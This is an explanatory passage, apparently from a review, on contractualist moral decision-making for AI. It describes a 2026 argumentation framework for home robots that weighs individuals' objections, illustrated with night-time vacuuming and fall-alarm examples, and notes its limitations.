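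In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations and use them to revise it. They sort the commentators' points into possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. In their proposal for AI, Levine, Franklin and colleagues hope that designers who prefer another moral ideal, such as maximizing well-being, will look for resource-efficient approximations of that ideal instead.

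### Comparing objections instead of gains

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) takes a different approach to contractualist AI. It presents a formal method for comparing arguments, intended for machines such as home robots. The method follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an action is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would allow it.

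For each person an action affects, the system records how strongly the action promotes or violates each of that person's values. An effect that passes the person's threshold becomes a reason for or against the action. The system then builds an argument from each reason and works out which arguments survive attacks from the others. Each reason must belong to one individual and be one that anyone in the same position could give. This last condition resembles universalization, but it applies to people's objections and does not require imagining that everyone acts at once.

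Several weak reasons do not add up to a strong one. If three residents would mildly prefer a robot to vacuum at night and a fourth badly needs sleep, the fourth resident's objection can prevail no matter how many others want a clean floor. The system also doesn't require everyone to gain. Suppose the robot sounds an alarm because one resident has fallen, waking another who gets nothing in return. The product of their gains is negative, so a formula based on that product would reject the alarm unless the sleeper were compensated. When the system weighs reasons instead, the need for help can outweigh the lost sleep.

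Marcos-Vidal and colleagues illustrate their system with a worked example set in a home but do not test it on real disputes. The system's conclusions depend on the strengths, thresholds and priorities that someone supplies. A language model might estimate these from a conversation, but it could then misjudge other people's wishes in the same ways as an agent that simulates a negotiation.
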